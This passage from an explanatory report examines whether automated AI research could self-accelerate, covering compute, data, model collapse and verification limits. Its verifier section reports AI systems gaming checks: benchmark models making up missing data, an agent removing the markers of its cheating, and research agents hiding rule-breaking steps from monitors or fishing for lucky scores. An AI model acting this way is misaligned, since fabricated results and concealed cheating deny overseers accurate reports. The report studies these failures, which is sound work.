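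Forethought concludes that ρ is probably between −0.2 and 0, and that the exact value matters little until the amount of thinking has grown about 100,000-fold. The formula suggests that it matters sooner, since a thousandfold increase in thinking makes progress 10 times as fast if ρ is −0.2 and 32 times as fast if ρ is 0. Forethought gives a 10 to 40 per cent chance that effective training compute will at some point rise 100,000-fold within a year without more hardware.

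### Algorithms that need large machines

These calculations assume that an improvement in algorithms is equally valuable on any amount of hardware. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) had estimated that, between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms reduced the compute needed to train a language model to a given level of performance by a factor of 22,000. Gundlach and colleagues tried to identify the inventions responsible.

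Researchers began by removing or replacing parts of a small modern model one at a time and measuring how much more compute it needed to reach the same loss. Most changes altered the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Multiplying the separate gains suggested a total of 21.7-fold over older designs, but testing the changes together showed only 7.9-fold. Even with generous allowances for inventions the researchers couldn't test, the total gain for small models stayed below 100-fold.

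Most of the remaining gain seems to come from two changes that become more valuable as models grow. The first was replacing LSTMs, which read text one fragment at a time and carry forward a running memory, with transformers. An LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as a transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower loss, which requires larger models. Extrapolating this trend to 2023 training budgets gives a 352-fold gain. The second change, Hoffmann and colleagues' correction to the balance between model size and data, adds a further 3.7-fold gain.

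Together with smaller improvements, these changes account for a total gain of about 3,360-fold. Measured logarithmically, 88 per cent of that gain comes from the two changes that depend on scale. With small training budgets, algorithms might have improved only 20-fold, less than the 32-fold hardware gain that Moore's law would bring in a decade.

The exact figures are uncertain because the researchers had to extrapolate a long way from experiments whose largest transformer had only 29 million parameters. They didn't test training data or anything invented after 2023, and LSTMs might have done better with more careful tuning. *Algorithmic progress in language models*, which used published results instead of new experiments, had found that changes in how steeply models improve with scale contributed almost nothing. But controlled experiments are better at separating the effect of an invention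 from the growth in compute around it. Cunningham and colleagues also accept that past progress was mostly biased towards large scale.

Gundlach and colleagues also show that measured progress can continue without new inventions. If a company trains the same kind of transformer every year with more compute, the model's efficiency appears to rise by 63 per cent a year relative to LSTMs, because the advantage of transformers grows with scale. There is no rise when the baseline is an ordinary transformer.

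If the supply of chips stopped growing, this part of measured progress would stop as well. New inventions would also be harder to recognise, since some of the best might look useless in small experiments. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the extreme case with the formula

capability = min(A, T) × T,

where A is the quality of the algorithms, T is training compute, and min means whichever is smaller. If T is 100 and A is 1,000, capability is 10,000, and even a perfect algorithm would not raise it. Doubling the compute would quadruple it.

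A milder slowdown could still matter. Gundlach and colleagues' results suggest that efficiency improved about 1.5-fold a year in small models, compared with 2.5-fold at the frontier. If progress on fixed chips were as slow as in small models, self-sustaining acceleration would require each extra ECI point to make research about 42 per cent more productive, instead of 15 per cent.

Cunningham and colleagues also offer the reply that researchers may have found algorithms suited to large machines because companies were building such machines. Researchers had little reason to look for methods that would help only with a million times more compute, and no way to test them. If computing power stopped growing, people or AI systems could look for ways to get more out of small training runs, as university laboratories already do. Companies with fewer chips offer some support for this. Epoch AI notes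 that a shortage of compute pushes them towards efficient methods, and it credits DeepSeek with several. But these companies can also learn from the leaders' large experiments, so their success doesn't show how fast research could advance if nobody's computing power grew.

The supply of chips can also grow. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy in which AI raises output and the extra output pays for more research. In its simulation, full automation of software research and 5 per cent automation elsewhere lead to infinite growth within six years. In the model, bottlenecks don't prevent this if automation advances quickly enough. But politics could slow the growth in compute. Cunningham and colleagues report that local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data centre projects in the first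 three months of 2026.

### How far research can be divided

Even unlimited chips would not make research instantaneous. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, starts from the premise that duplicating work adds less in research than in ordinary production. A factory that doubles its workers and machines can at least make twice as much of the same product, but two research teams that make the same discovery achieve little more than one team would.

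Economists often allow for such duplication with an exponent, which *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) calls the "stepping-on-toes" parameter. If it is 0.5, four times as many researchers make progress only twice as fast, and a million times as many make it a thousand times as fast. But the exponent sets no upper limit on the speed of progress, so enough researchers could make any amount of progress in ten minutes. Trammell considers that implausible, because no number of engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes. They would have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over.

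AI research has similar steps. Each step of a training run depends on the one before, and researchers often need the result of one experiment to choose the next. Suppose an advance takes five rounds, each with two weeks of thinking and two weeks of experiments. If AI eliminated the thinking time, the advance would take ten weeks instead of twenty. More chips would let researchers test more ideas in each round, which might reduce the number of rounds to three and the time to six weeks. To go much faster, they would need faster chips or shorter experiments.

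No machine could skip the rounds by trying every possible setting at once. Even if each parameter could take only two values, a model with 10 trillion parameters would have 2^(10 trillion) settings. With present technology, a device that stored them all would be so large that light would take far longer than the age of the universe to cross it.

A large number of AI researchers would also have to divide up the work, avoid repeating one another and combine their results. In some ways they would find this easier than people do, since copies of a model start with the same knowledge and can share records immediately. Trammell expects that to bring a large one-time gain. But the copies also share biases. He suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to develop quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Niels Bohr. Developers might eventually be able to make AI teams more varied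 than human ones.

Trammell uses the term "parallelization technology" for whatever lets more researchers work usefully at the same time, such as accurate simulators or software that coordinates teams of agents. At any moment, either the number of researchers or this technology limits progress, whichever is scarcer. In a world where automated research would otherwise accelerate without end, there are three cases:

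- If parallelization technology improves at least as fast as the supply of research effort, the explosion happens as in the usual models.
- If it improves more slowly than research effort but faster than the technology that the research is improving, the explosion still happens, but more slowly.
- If it improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate, but growth doesn't keep accelerating.

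Past growth rates can't show which case applies. Trammell thinks a shortage of researchers was usually the tighter limit, so history offers little evidence about what happens when researchers are plentiful. The limit also mainly restricts the gains from adding researchers. AI systems could still speed up research by choosing experiments better, so that fewer are wasted and fewer rounds are needed.

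### Experiments that could settle the questions

Ho and Whitfill suggest giving researchers random compute budgets and comparing how much they achieve. Cunningham and colleagues propose randomly varying both compute and the number of researchers, which would directly show how well one replaces the other but would be expensive. Companies could do this more cheaply by using AI agents in place of the extra people. The cheapest option would be to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

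The survey would probably reveal little about a ceiling, since managers can't be expected to distinguish a 40 per cent gain from a 41 per cent one. Agents are more promising because a company can vary their number a thousandfold, and at that scale the same two values of ρ predict 10-fold and 32-fold speed-ups. The company would have to keep separate records of the chips used to run the agents and those used for experiments.

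Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of agents the same problem, such as the NanoGPT speedrun, for a fixed period. Fixing the period helps separate the effect of duplicated work from the growing difficulty of finding improvements. Researchers could then repeat the test with better coordination tools to see how quickly the useful group size grows. They could also examine past speedrun records. Different teams could have found improvements that work independently at the same time, but improvements that rely on earlier ones probably had to come in sequence.

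To test whether algorithms depend on scale, researchers would have to compare old and new methods at several model sizes, including some near the frontier. Only a few companies have enough compute for that. The speedrun can't replace such tests, because its models are far too small.

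## Limits from data

A company with plenty of compute could still run short of training material, because buying more chips doesn't produce more human writing. AI systems can write training text, but models that learn from it may lose some of what the human text contained. As far as data is concerned, premise 5 depends on whether AI systems can produce the training data their successors need.

### Quantity, quality and coverage

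Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) distinguishes three kinds of data shortage. An AI company lacks quantity if it needs more of what it already has, such as encyclopedia articles. It lacks quality if its examples of a skill aren't good enough, such as when it has students' attempts at hard mathematics problems but needs experts' worked solutions. It lacks coverage if its data don't show a skill at all. For example, thousands of finished financial spreadsheets don't show the steps analysts took to build them.

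Getting more of one kind of data may not relieve a shortage of another. For example, ten times as many web pages would teach a model little about running a particular factory if nobody there has written down how they do it.

### How much human text there is

Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Will we run out of data?*, estimate the usable stock of public human text at about 300 trillion fragments, with a range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. A fragment averages about 0.8 of an English word. The estimate excludes text too poor for training and allows for using the same text several times. Books make up little of the stock. *Institutional Books 1.0* (2025) describes a collection of over a million volumes from Harvard's library that contains about 242 billion fragments, less than a thousandth of the total.

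Meta trained its first Llama model on 1.4 trillion fragments of text and Llama 3 on 15 trillion. If this growth continues, Villalobos and colleagues expect developers to use up the whole stock of text between 2026 and 2032. In 2022, they forecast that high-quality text would run out by 2024. They raised their estimate of the stock after other researchers showed that carefully filtered web pages can be better than books and papers, and that models can be trained on the same text several times with little harm.

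Developers could also keep enlarging their models without adding text. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that this could improve models as much as using up to 100 times more compute would, before the gains level off. They level off because, in Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, adding parameters doesn't reduce the penalty for limited data. With 300 trillion fragments, that penalty is 411/D^0.28, or about 0.04, so no number of parameters could bring the loss below 1.69 + 0.04 = 1.73.

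A lack of quantity is probably the least serious of the three data shortages for a self-improving system. Forethought accepts that limited text has already reduced the gains from larger pretraining runs, but says reinforcement learning kept overall progress going. Researchers can reuse data in every experiment, and better algorithms can reduce how much data a model needs. Cunningham and colleagues cite *Algorithmic progress in language models* as evidence that most past gains from better algorithms were of this kind. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho, who worked on that study, calls the evidence weak because small changes to the method sometimes reversed the result.

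### How model collapse works

Synthetic data could extend the stock, but it risks model collapse, in which models get worse as each one trains on the output of the last. *RAG Collapse* (2026) explains the cause with a die. Suppose someone rolls a fair die ten times and then makes a new die whose probabilities match the results. There is a 16 per cent chance that no 2 comes up, and then neither the new die nor any later copy can land on 2. The chance that the new die is missing at least one of the six numbers is 73 per cent.

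The same thing can happen to rare facts in text:

1. A model learns from human documents, one in a thousand of which mentions a certain fact.
2. The model writes 1,000 documents to train its successor. Even if it learned every probability perfectly, the chance that none of them mentions the fact is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 37 per cent.
3. If the fact is missing, the successor can't learn it. If it happens to appear twice, the successor learns that it is twice as common as it really is.
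4. The successor writes the next 1,000 documents, and so on. After ten generations, the chance that the fact has disappeared is about 84 per cent.

A pattern found in one document in ten would almost certainly survive all ten generations, so rare patterns disappear first. After enough generations, only one pattern would remain. Real models also introduce other errors, because a network may be unable to represent the data exactly and training may not find the best parameters.

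Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues made the problem widely known in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024). They trained a small language model on Wikipedia text, used it to generate a replacement dataset of the same size, trained the next version on that, and repeated the process. Later versions got worse at predicting real text. They produced more and more of the text to which the original model assigned a high probability, along with some strange text that it would never have produced. When the researchers kept a random 10 per cent of the original data in each round, performance declined only slightly.

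In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) trained series of small language models on simple children's stories. Errors grew from one generation to the next when each model's output replaced the previous data, but stayed level or fell when the researchers added it to all the earlier data.

They also proved a version of this for a much simpler kind of model. When new data replace old, each generation adds the same amount of error, so the total grows as 1 + 1 + 1 + … When data accumulate, the newest batch is only 1/n of the dataset in round n, and the error it adds shrinks with the square of that share. The total is

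1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + …,

which never exceeds 1.65. Merely having more data isn't enough. If the dataset grows at the same rate but consists entirely of the latest model's output, the total is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which grows slowly but without limit.

A limit on average error doesn't guarantee that rare cases survive. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained an image generator on accumulated pictures of faces, its output still varied in major ways, such as by gender, but no longer seemed to include details such as glasses. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found eight definitions of model collapse in 28 papers. They take the loss of rare cases seriously, but argue that the most catastrophic predictions depend on developers deleting their real data after every round, which developers have no reason to do. Losing rare cases could be a particular problem for automated research,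 where the most useful example is often unusual.

Theorists still disagree about how much synthetic data is safe. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) calls collapse inevitable when models train only on synthetic data, but *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) finds that a model can learn entirely from another model's output without collapsing if that other model learns only from stable sources. *Context Collapse* (2026) cites a proof that as little as 0.1 per cent synthetic data can stop a model from improving. Large pretraining experiments have not found an effect this severe.

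### Synthetic data in practice

Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, trained over 1,000 language models on different mixtures of natural and synthetic text. With large amounts of data, models trained on one third rephrased web pages and two thirds ordinary ones reached a given loss 5 to 10 times faster than models trained on ordinary pages alone. Training on rephrased pages alone was no better than training on ordinary ones, and training on textbook chapters invented by a model was notably worse. The experiment covered only one round of training on synthetic data, so it can't show what happens over many generations.

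Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, had models rewrite web pages as mathematics problems, tables, tutorials, and questions with answers. They then mixed the rewritten text in equal parts with original pages. Training on any of the four formats produced better scores than training on the best ordinary web dataset they tested. Mathematics problems did best, averaging 15.3 on twelve benchmarks, compared with 13.8 for the web dataset.

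The size of the model that did the rewriting hardly mattered. A model with 1 billion parameters produced slightly better training data than one with 27 billion, even for training a model with 6.2 billion, so a small model can help to train a larger one. But the result is a bad sign for bootstrapping, because it suggests that a better model would not produce better training data for its successor. The likely reason is that rewriting rearranges knowledge already in the human pages, so the rewriting model's own knowledge adds little.

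This may not hold for harder tasks. With one set of more complicated rewriting instructions, a model with 4 billion parameters did better than one with 1 billion. In mathematics and programming, a more capable model can also solve harder problems, and an automatic check can remove wrong solutions before its successor trains on them.

### Better data as a source of progress

Researchers usually count any improvement that extra compute doesn't explain as algorithmic progress. Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that much of this progress comes from better data. His main example is Qwen3, a Chinese model that has almost the same architecture and training method as Meta's Llama 2 but performs far better. He attributes nearly all of the difference to Qwen3's larger datasets, which contain far more mathematics, code and exam-style questions. Millidge admits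 offering little detailed evidence, and proposes training old and new designs on old and new data with equal compute to test his claim.

*Pretraining progress is mostly data*, published in September 2026, reports an experiment much like this. The researchers combined model designs and public datasets from 2019 to 2025 in small training runs. Newer data reduced the compute needed for a given benchmark score 12-fold, and newer designs reduced it 3.7-fold. Changing both reduced it 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over the six years. That is far less than the 44-fold reduction (12 × 3.7) expected if the gains didn't overlap.

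These results support Millidge, but only for small models and fairly easy tests. Large models have room to learn from poor text as well as good, so careful selection may help them less. Small experiments also can't show the value of many design improvements, which matter mainly because they make very large training runs possible. The researchers didn't test synthetic data or reinforcement learning, the source of many recent gains.

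If better data caused much of past progress, forecasts of self-improvement may extrapolate a trend that can't continue. Most of the newer datasets in the experiment were better selections from the same crawl of the web, and selection can improve only so much. As an extreme case, suppose that algorithmic efficiency has tripled each year and that data supplied two thirds of the gain on a logarithmic scale. If the gains from data stopped while research effort kept growing as before, efficiency would grow only 1.44-fold a year. By Cunningham and colleagues' condition, each extra ECI point would then have to make research about 46 per cent more productive, instead of 15 per cent, for progress to accelerate without outside inputs.

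But automated researchers might be especially good at improving data. Ryan Greenblatt, quoted in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, notes that much past work on datasets consisted of ideas that researchers could test simply by training a model on each version and comparing scores. Ho adds that shortages of compute may matter less if progress comes from data, because better data may be useful without larger training runs. He suggests that better environments for reinforcement learning might be enough for a software intelligence explosion, though the easy improvements could soon run out, as in the apple-picking model.

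### Data above the human level

Most improvements in data quality so far have drawn on what people already knew or had made. Developers filter out bad text, pay experts to demonstrate their work, or ask a model to reproduce software that people wrote. OpenAI reportedly paid over 100 former investment bankers about $150 an hour to build financial models as training examples. Forethought uses the term "human-quality ceiling" for the best data that developers can easily get this way.

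To get past this ceiling, AI would have to construct better examples instead of collecting them. As in AlphaZero's self-play, a model could run for a long time on each problem, and developers could train its successor on the results. But this uses compute that collecting human examples doesn't.

New techniques also lack training data. Language models train on 100,000 to a million times as many words as a person ever reads or hears. They understand transformers well partly because people have written millions of articles, tutorials and programs about them. If an AI system invented a replacement for the transformer, no such body of writing would exist. Forethought therefore expects that AI could match human researchers on existing techniques but fall behind them on its own inventions.

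AI could write millions of examples of the new technique in use, which would take more compute. It could also learn to manage with fewer examples, and the problem would disappear if it needed as few as people do. Until then, Forethought argues, companies must either use the extra compute or avoid some promising inventions, and both slow progress.

### Whether the handicap stays the same

Forethought nevertheless concludes that neither problem would stop progress from accelerating, because "the handicap is the same at every stage". Suppose the step from human-level AI to somewhat superhuman AI would take four months, and the step from there to superintelligence one month. If data problems make each step 50 per cent longer, the steps take six months and one and a half months, so progress is slower but still accelerates.

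The conclusion depends on how the handicap changes from step to step. In the table, each step would take half as long as the last if data were no problem. The handicap makes the first step 1.5 times as long, and then either stays at 1.5 or triples with every step.

| Step | No data problem | Constant handicap | Growing handicap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 2 | 4 | 6 | 18 |
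| 3 | 2 | 3 | 27 |
| 4 | 1 | 1.5 | 40.5 |

Each step still takes half as long as the one before with the constant handicap, but 50 per cent longer with the growing one. Forethought's argument doesn't require the handicap to be exactly constant, because progress in this example would accelerate as long as the handicap grew less than twofold per step.

If gathering data instead added a fixed two months to every step, the steps would take 10, 6, 4 and 3 months, and later ones would approach two months. Ord expects a minimum cycle time of this kind.

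Forethought reasons that later steps are no more short of data than earlier ones, because every step above the ceiling lacks human examples and every new technique lacks a body of writing, but it has no measurements to support this. The shortage could get worse if each new technique built on the last, since AI would then have little to read about either. Constructing better examples could also take more compute as the problems got harder.

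It could also shrink if AI became better at learning from few examples. Forethought also considers whether data might gradually become harder to improve as they approach the human level. In that case, past progress would already reflect the slowdown, which would end above the ceiling. Forethought thinks a single slowdown at the ceiling is more likely, and would be surprised if data problems more than doubled the length of an intelligence explosion.

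A company could test part of this by training a model only on text written before a certain technique existed, and measuring how many synthetic examples it needs before it can use the technique well. Repeating the test with a later technique that builds on the first would show whether the number of examples needed grows.

### Skills that nobody has recorded

The sceptics quoted in Transformer's July 2026 article *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* are more concerned about coverage. Tom Reed, a former researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, argues that AI research involves many skills, from designing experiments to running huge computer clusters, that people learn through experience. Learning from fewer examples wouldn't help if no examples exist. Reed expects that even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and explained their work, the first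 months of recordings would not be enough, and researchers would need more time to learn how to use them. He thinks such delays could add several years.

People who build training environments describe a similar shortage. Peter McIntyre, whose company makes them for AI developers, told Transformer that he can hire only so many top experts in attacking AI systems, and that expanding too fast produces "slop". His account is direct evidence of a shortage today, but not of how long it would last if AI could do the experts' work.

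Synthetic data may not fill these gaps, because a model that doesn't understand a messy real-world job can't produce realistic examples of it. The article's main example is self-driving cars, which have taken decades to develop, whereas AlphaZero mastered chess in hours. Cars have to learn slowly partly because mistakes on the road are dangerous.

These examples are stronger evidence about factories and roads than about AI software. Companies can record almost everything their researchers and agents do on a computer, and can test most software without risk to anyone. Skill at choosing research directions is harder to record, and the results of a choice may take months to appear. Forethought agrees that a lack of such data could significantly delay the automation of AI research. It disagrees with the sceptics mostly about what happens once that research is automated.

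Forethought expects automated researchers to invent a method that learns as efficiently as people do, and to develop it mainly on digital tasks. It argues that learning methods transfer well even when trained models don't. For example, AlphaZero's method worked for several games, and transformers, designed for language, also work for images. But AlphaZero had to play a huge number of matches to learn each game, and transformers beat older vision networks only after training on hundreds of millions of images. So these examples are evidence that a method can work in many fields, but not that it will need little data in each.

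If such a method existed, a thousand people recording their work for four months would produce over 300 years of experience in one job. Forethought guesses that AI would learn most work in competitive industries within a year, but acknowledges that companies might refuse to share valuable data.

### Learning only between models

*Twenty Years from RSI to Takeoff*, a LessWrong forecast from August 2026, emphasises how slowly AI systems learn. A model may think 100 to 1,000 times as fast as a person, but AI systems acquire deep new skills only when developers train the next model. Training takes weeks to months, and most of that time is computation that automating the researchers would not shorten. This wait resembles the fixed delay of two months per step, except that more compute could reduce it.

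The forecast therefore depends on the supply of chips. Its author expects growth in compute to slow from about 2028 and more sharply after 2032, until robots can build factories and more robots. If robot industry then doubled every year, it would produce about 1,000 times as much computing hardware within a decade, and training could become fast enough for superintelligence by 2050 at the latest. One commenter objected that models had recently improved so quickly that superintelligence seemed likely by 2030. Others doubted that chip production would slow so much.

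The author gives a 50 per cent chance of takeoff by 2032 and doesn't present 2050 as the most likely date. The 2050 date assumes that neither humans nor machines find a substantially better way for AI to learn. Models can already learn some things from the text they are given, without further training. If they could acquire deep skills this way, gaining those skills would no longer require a new model.

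## Limits from checking the results

Synthetic data helps a successor only if something filters out the bad answers, and a new training method is useful only if someone can tell that it works. Both need a verifier, meaning a proof checker, test, model or person that judges whether an answer or a change is better. If a company didn't have enough reliable verifiers, premise 5 would be false however many chips and ideas it had.

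Suppose an AI system proposes 1,000 changes to its successor, of which 100 would improve it and 900 would make it worse. A verifier that judges each change correctly 99 per cent of the time accepts 99 improvements and 9 mistakes. At 90 per cent accuracy, it accepts 90 of each. At 60 per cent, it accepts 60 improvements and 360 mistakes. Accepting changes by coin flip would let through 50 improvements and 450 mistakes, the same mix as in the proposals. If the system proposed ten times as many changes in the same mix, the verifier would accept ten times as many improvements and ten times as many mistakes. Improvements that the verifier can't recognise are accepted only by chance.

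### From proof checkers to expert opinion

In a survey of 1,250 papers, Chen and colleagues rank automatic verifiers in four levels of reliability, from proof checkers down to a model's confidence in its own answers. The less reliable verifiers can be used on more kinds of work. A proof checker needs a precise formal statement, while a model can rate its confidence in any answer.

| Verifier | What a pass shows | How it can mislead |
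|---|---|---|
| Proof checker | Every step follows from the rules | The formal statement may not be the one people meant |
| Tests and timings | The program works, or runs faster, on the cases tried | Other cases may fail, and a system can tailor its work to the test |
| Another model as judge | That model prefers the answer | It may favour long answers, or the one it sees first |
| The model's own confidence | The model agrees with itself | Confident mistakes pass |
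| Expert opinion | A knowledgeable person prefers the answer | Experts disagree, and their time is scarce |

Expert opinion comes last in the table because it is slow and inconsistent. A model's confidence is not a better guide, and people still have nothing better than expert opinion for choices such as which research question to pursue.

The survey sorts self-improving systems by what they improve and who checks the result. A system may improve its behaviour in use, its parameters through training, its own evaluator, or the research process. A person may review every change, people may audit a loop that runs on an automatic signal, or there may be no human review. Most of the papers describe audited loops.

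Chen and colleagues found more convincing improvements in systems with more reliable verifiers. AlphaEvolve, for example, runs and times every program it proposes. Systems that write whole scientific papers have done less well. In one test, an automated reviewer that read only the manuscripts rated the best agent's papers as highly as the average human submission to a leading conference. The papers looked weaker when reviewers also examined the work behind them.

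The survey concludes that "self-improvement is only as real as its verification". It advises forecasters to watch whether AI systems become reliable judges of open-ended research, rather than benchmark scores. It describes the link between verifiers and improvement as an observed pattern that has not been measured. It also suggests that researchers may prefer topics where results are easy to check, because experiments there are quick to run and publish. That preference would produce more success stories in those fields even if verification mattered less than it appears to.

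### The gap between generating and verifying answers

Solving a sudoku can take an hour, but checking a completed one takes a minute. A model may likewise recognise correct answers that it rarely produces. Researchers call this difference the generation–verification gap. To measure it, they can have a model answer each question many times, have a verifier choose among the answers, and compare the accuracy of the chosen answers with the average accuracy of all the answers. The test needs questions with known answers, even if the model never sees those answers.

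Suppose a model gets each of 100 questions right 40 per cent of the time. When it ranks its own answers, it puts a right answer first on 80 of the questions and the same wrong answer first every time on each of the other 20. Choosing its top-ranked answer to every question raises its accuracy from 40 to 80 per cent, so the gap is 40 percentage points.

Training on these picks can raise the model's score from 40 to 80 per cent. But the model then accepts every answer it writes, so the gap is zero and another round changes nothing. It also now gets the last 20 questions wrong every time, whereas before training it got them right 40 per cent of the time. To improve further, it needs a verifier that catches mistakes the model misses.

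Experiments support this. In 2024, Huang and colleagues found that language models largely failed to correct their own reasoning without outside feedback, and sometimes made their answers worse. A more recent study, *Mirror Loop*, had models from three companies criticise and revise their own work ten times. According to the survey, the amount of new information in each revision fell by 55 per cent from start to finish, and the models mostly reworded what they had already written. A single outside check in the third round was enough to make them add new information again.

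Self-checking still has some value while the gap remains. In the 2026 experiment *Self-Verified Distillation*, a model improved at mathematics, science and programming by training on its own solutions that it had judged correct without an answer key. It is unclear where such gains stop, according to the survey.

A model can also keep learning by setting itself harder problems. Systems such as R-Zero use one copy of a model to pose problems at the limit of what another copy can solve. This works best when a program can check the answers. Even then, the first copy may settle on a narrow range of problems that earn rewards, and the second copy runs out of new things to learn.

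### Learning to satisfy a flawed verifier

Training against a flawed verifier can make a model worse, not just stall its progress. Suppose a verifier rewards correct answers but also gives slightly higher scores to long ones. At first, the easiest way for a model to raise its score is to get more answers right. Once only hard questions remain, writing more is easier, and eventually the padding makes the answers worse while the score keeps rising. Gao and colleagues measured this pattern in an early study of learned reward systems, where true quality peaked and then fell as training continued.

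The risk is greater if the model judges itself, because it has the same blind spots when it judges an answer as when it writes one. The survey describes work by Tan and colleagues on rewarding a model for confident answers. The training rewarded confident mistakes too much, so the model learned its worst errors most thoroughly.

A demand for results can have a similar effect. *SciIntegrity-Bench* put seven leading models in situations where the only honest response was to admit that they couldn't complete a task. They failed this test 34.2 per cent of the time. When the data for a study were missing, all seven made some up and differed only in whether they said so. A report with made-up data can pass if the verifier sees only the finished report and not how the agent produced it. Similarly, an agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine got a perfect score by removing the markers of its cheating.

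A system can sometimes detect that its verifier has stopped working. In *A-Evolve-Training*, an AI system spent several weeks improving a 30-billion-parameter model without human help. Partway through, its internal score reached record highs while its score on an outside test stayed the same. The system began to treat high internal scores as a warning sign. It finished eighth of about 4,000 entries on a public leaderboard, scoring 0.86, while the best human entry scored 0.87. This is encouraging, but the system could detect the problem only because it had an outside score to compare with its internal one.

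### OpenAI's mathematics manuscripts

Mathematics has the most reliable verifiers, so it shows what remains hard even with a proof checker. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. It had given the model roughly 4,000 problems, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that an average result used about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

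Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) reports that about 45 per cent of the manuscripts came with code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. A day later, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because one contained a sign error and the other two relied on that manuscript. None of the three had Lean code. OpenAI also revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*.

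A proof checker would have rejected the step with the wrong sign. Without one, people have to read the proofs. If each took two weeks, one expert would need over 15 years to check the roughly 400 manuscripts without Lean code. OpenAI has promised to add more Lean proofs, which would shorten the work.

Even a proof that passes needs some human checking, because the computer confirms only that the proof establishes the statement written in the Lean file. Xena gives the example of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. Lean's natural numbers include zero, so someone who forgets to exclude it writes a false statement, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. No proof of that statement could pass, but if a mistake makes a statement easier to prove than intended, a correct proof of the wrong theorem can pass.

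For about 38 of the 290 theorems with Lean code, the code did not state the manuscript's main theorem. OpenAI had not said that it did, and some files proved only intermediate results. Checking a statement can also be a large job. The AI company Axiom has a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a famously long theorem about symmetry. To be sure what it proves, someone would have to read about 5,600 lines of definitions.

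In September, OpenAI's model solved the Navier–Stokes problem, about whether the equations of fluid flow always have well-behaved solutions. Mint reports that it took about 88 hours to find the solution and another 17, about a fifth as long, to formalise and verify it. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* describes a later study in which a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge found that the Lean proof doesn't match the written paper. Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem. But mathematicians who study the paper to learn why the result is true may be studying a different argument from the one that was verified.

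A proof checker also doesn't test whether a theorem is worth having. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard looked at 30 of the October manuscripts in his field, number theory, and found only seven relevant, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

### Research with a score

AI research has cheap and costly checks too. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave Claude Opus 4.8 agents ten research problems with clear scores. Each problem was a known failing of language models, such as deception or agreeing with a user's mistaken belief. Five agents worked on each failing for up to 48 hours:

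1. An agent reads about earlier work and the other agents' results, then proposes a training method.
2. A monitoring model reads the code and rejects forbidden shortcuts, such as training on the test questions.
3. The agent uses the method to train a small model for about 30 minutes on one chip.
4. A separate program scores the trained model on three to five benchmarks and shares the result with the other agents.

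Each benchmark score is the share of the gap between the original model's performance and perfect performance that the method closes. The researchers combined the scores with a geometric mean, which multiplies them before taking a root. A method that closes 90 per cent of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third therefore scores zero overall, rather than the 60 per cent an ordinary average would give. This discourages agents from focusing on one easy benchmark.

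For all ten failings, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods chosen for further testing kept working on models up to 4.7 times as large. Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap on deception, while human researchers closed 20 per cent.

For the human comparison, 28 experienced researchers each had up to eight hours to propose a method. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven failings for which the researchers had proposed one, after about six hours on average. But the researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, and the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. If 150 equally good methods had random scoring errors of about 3 points, the top one would appear about 8 points better than it was. The hidden benchmark guards against this inflation, so it is better evidence than the comparison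 with the researchers.

The verifier needed careful design. When agents optimised a single benchmark, their gains did not carry over to other tests. The monitors caught cheating in 2.4 per cent of 1,601 runs. Some agents resubmitted the same method hoping for a lucky score, and others built training data to imitate the benchmark or hid a step that broke the rules.

In an earlier project, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had agents look for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's judgements. After 800 hours of agent work costing about $18,000, the best method closed 97 per cent of the gap to a model trained on the correct answers. So a weak verifier need not hold back a stronger model. However, the researchers scored the agents' methods against correct answers, which nobody would have for a problem beyond human ability.

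### Research without a score

No such score exists for choosing which study to run. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) tested whether models can make this choice as experienced researchers would. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals for AI safety research. Ten researchers rated them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their ratings.

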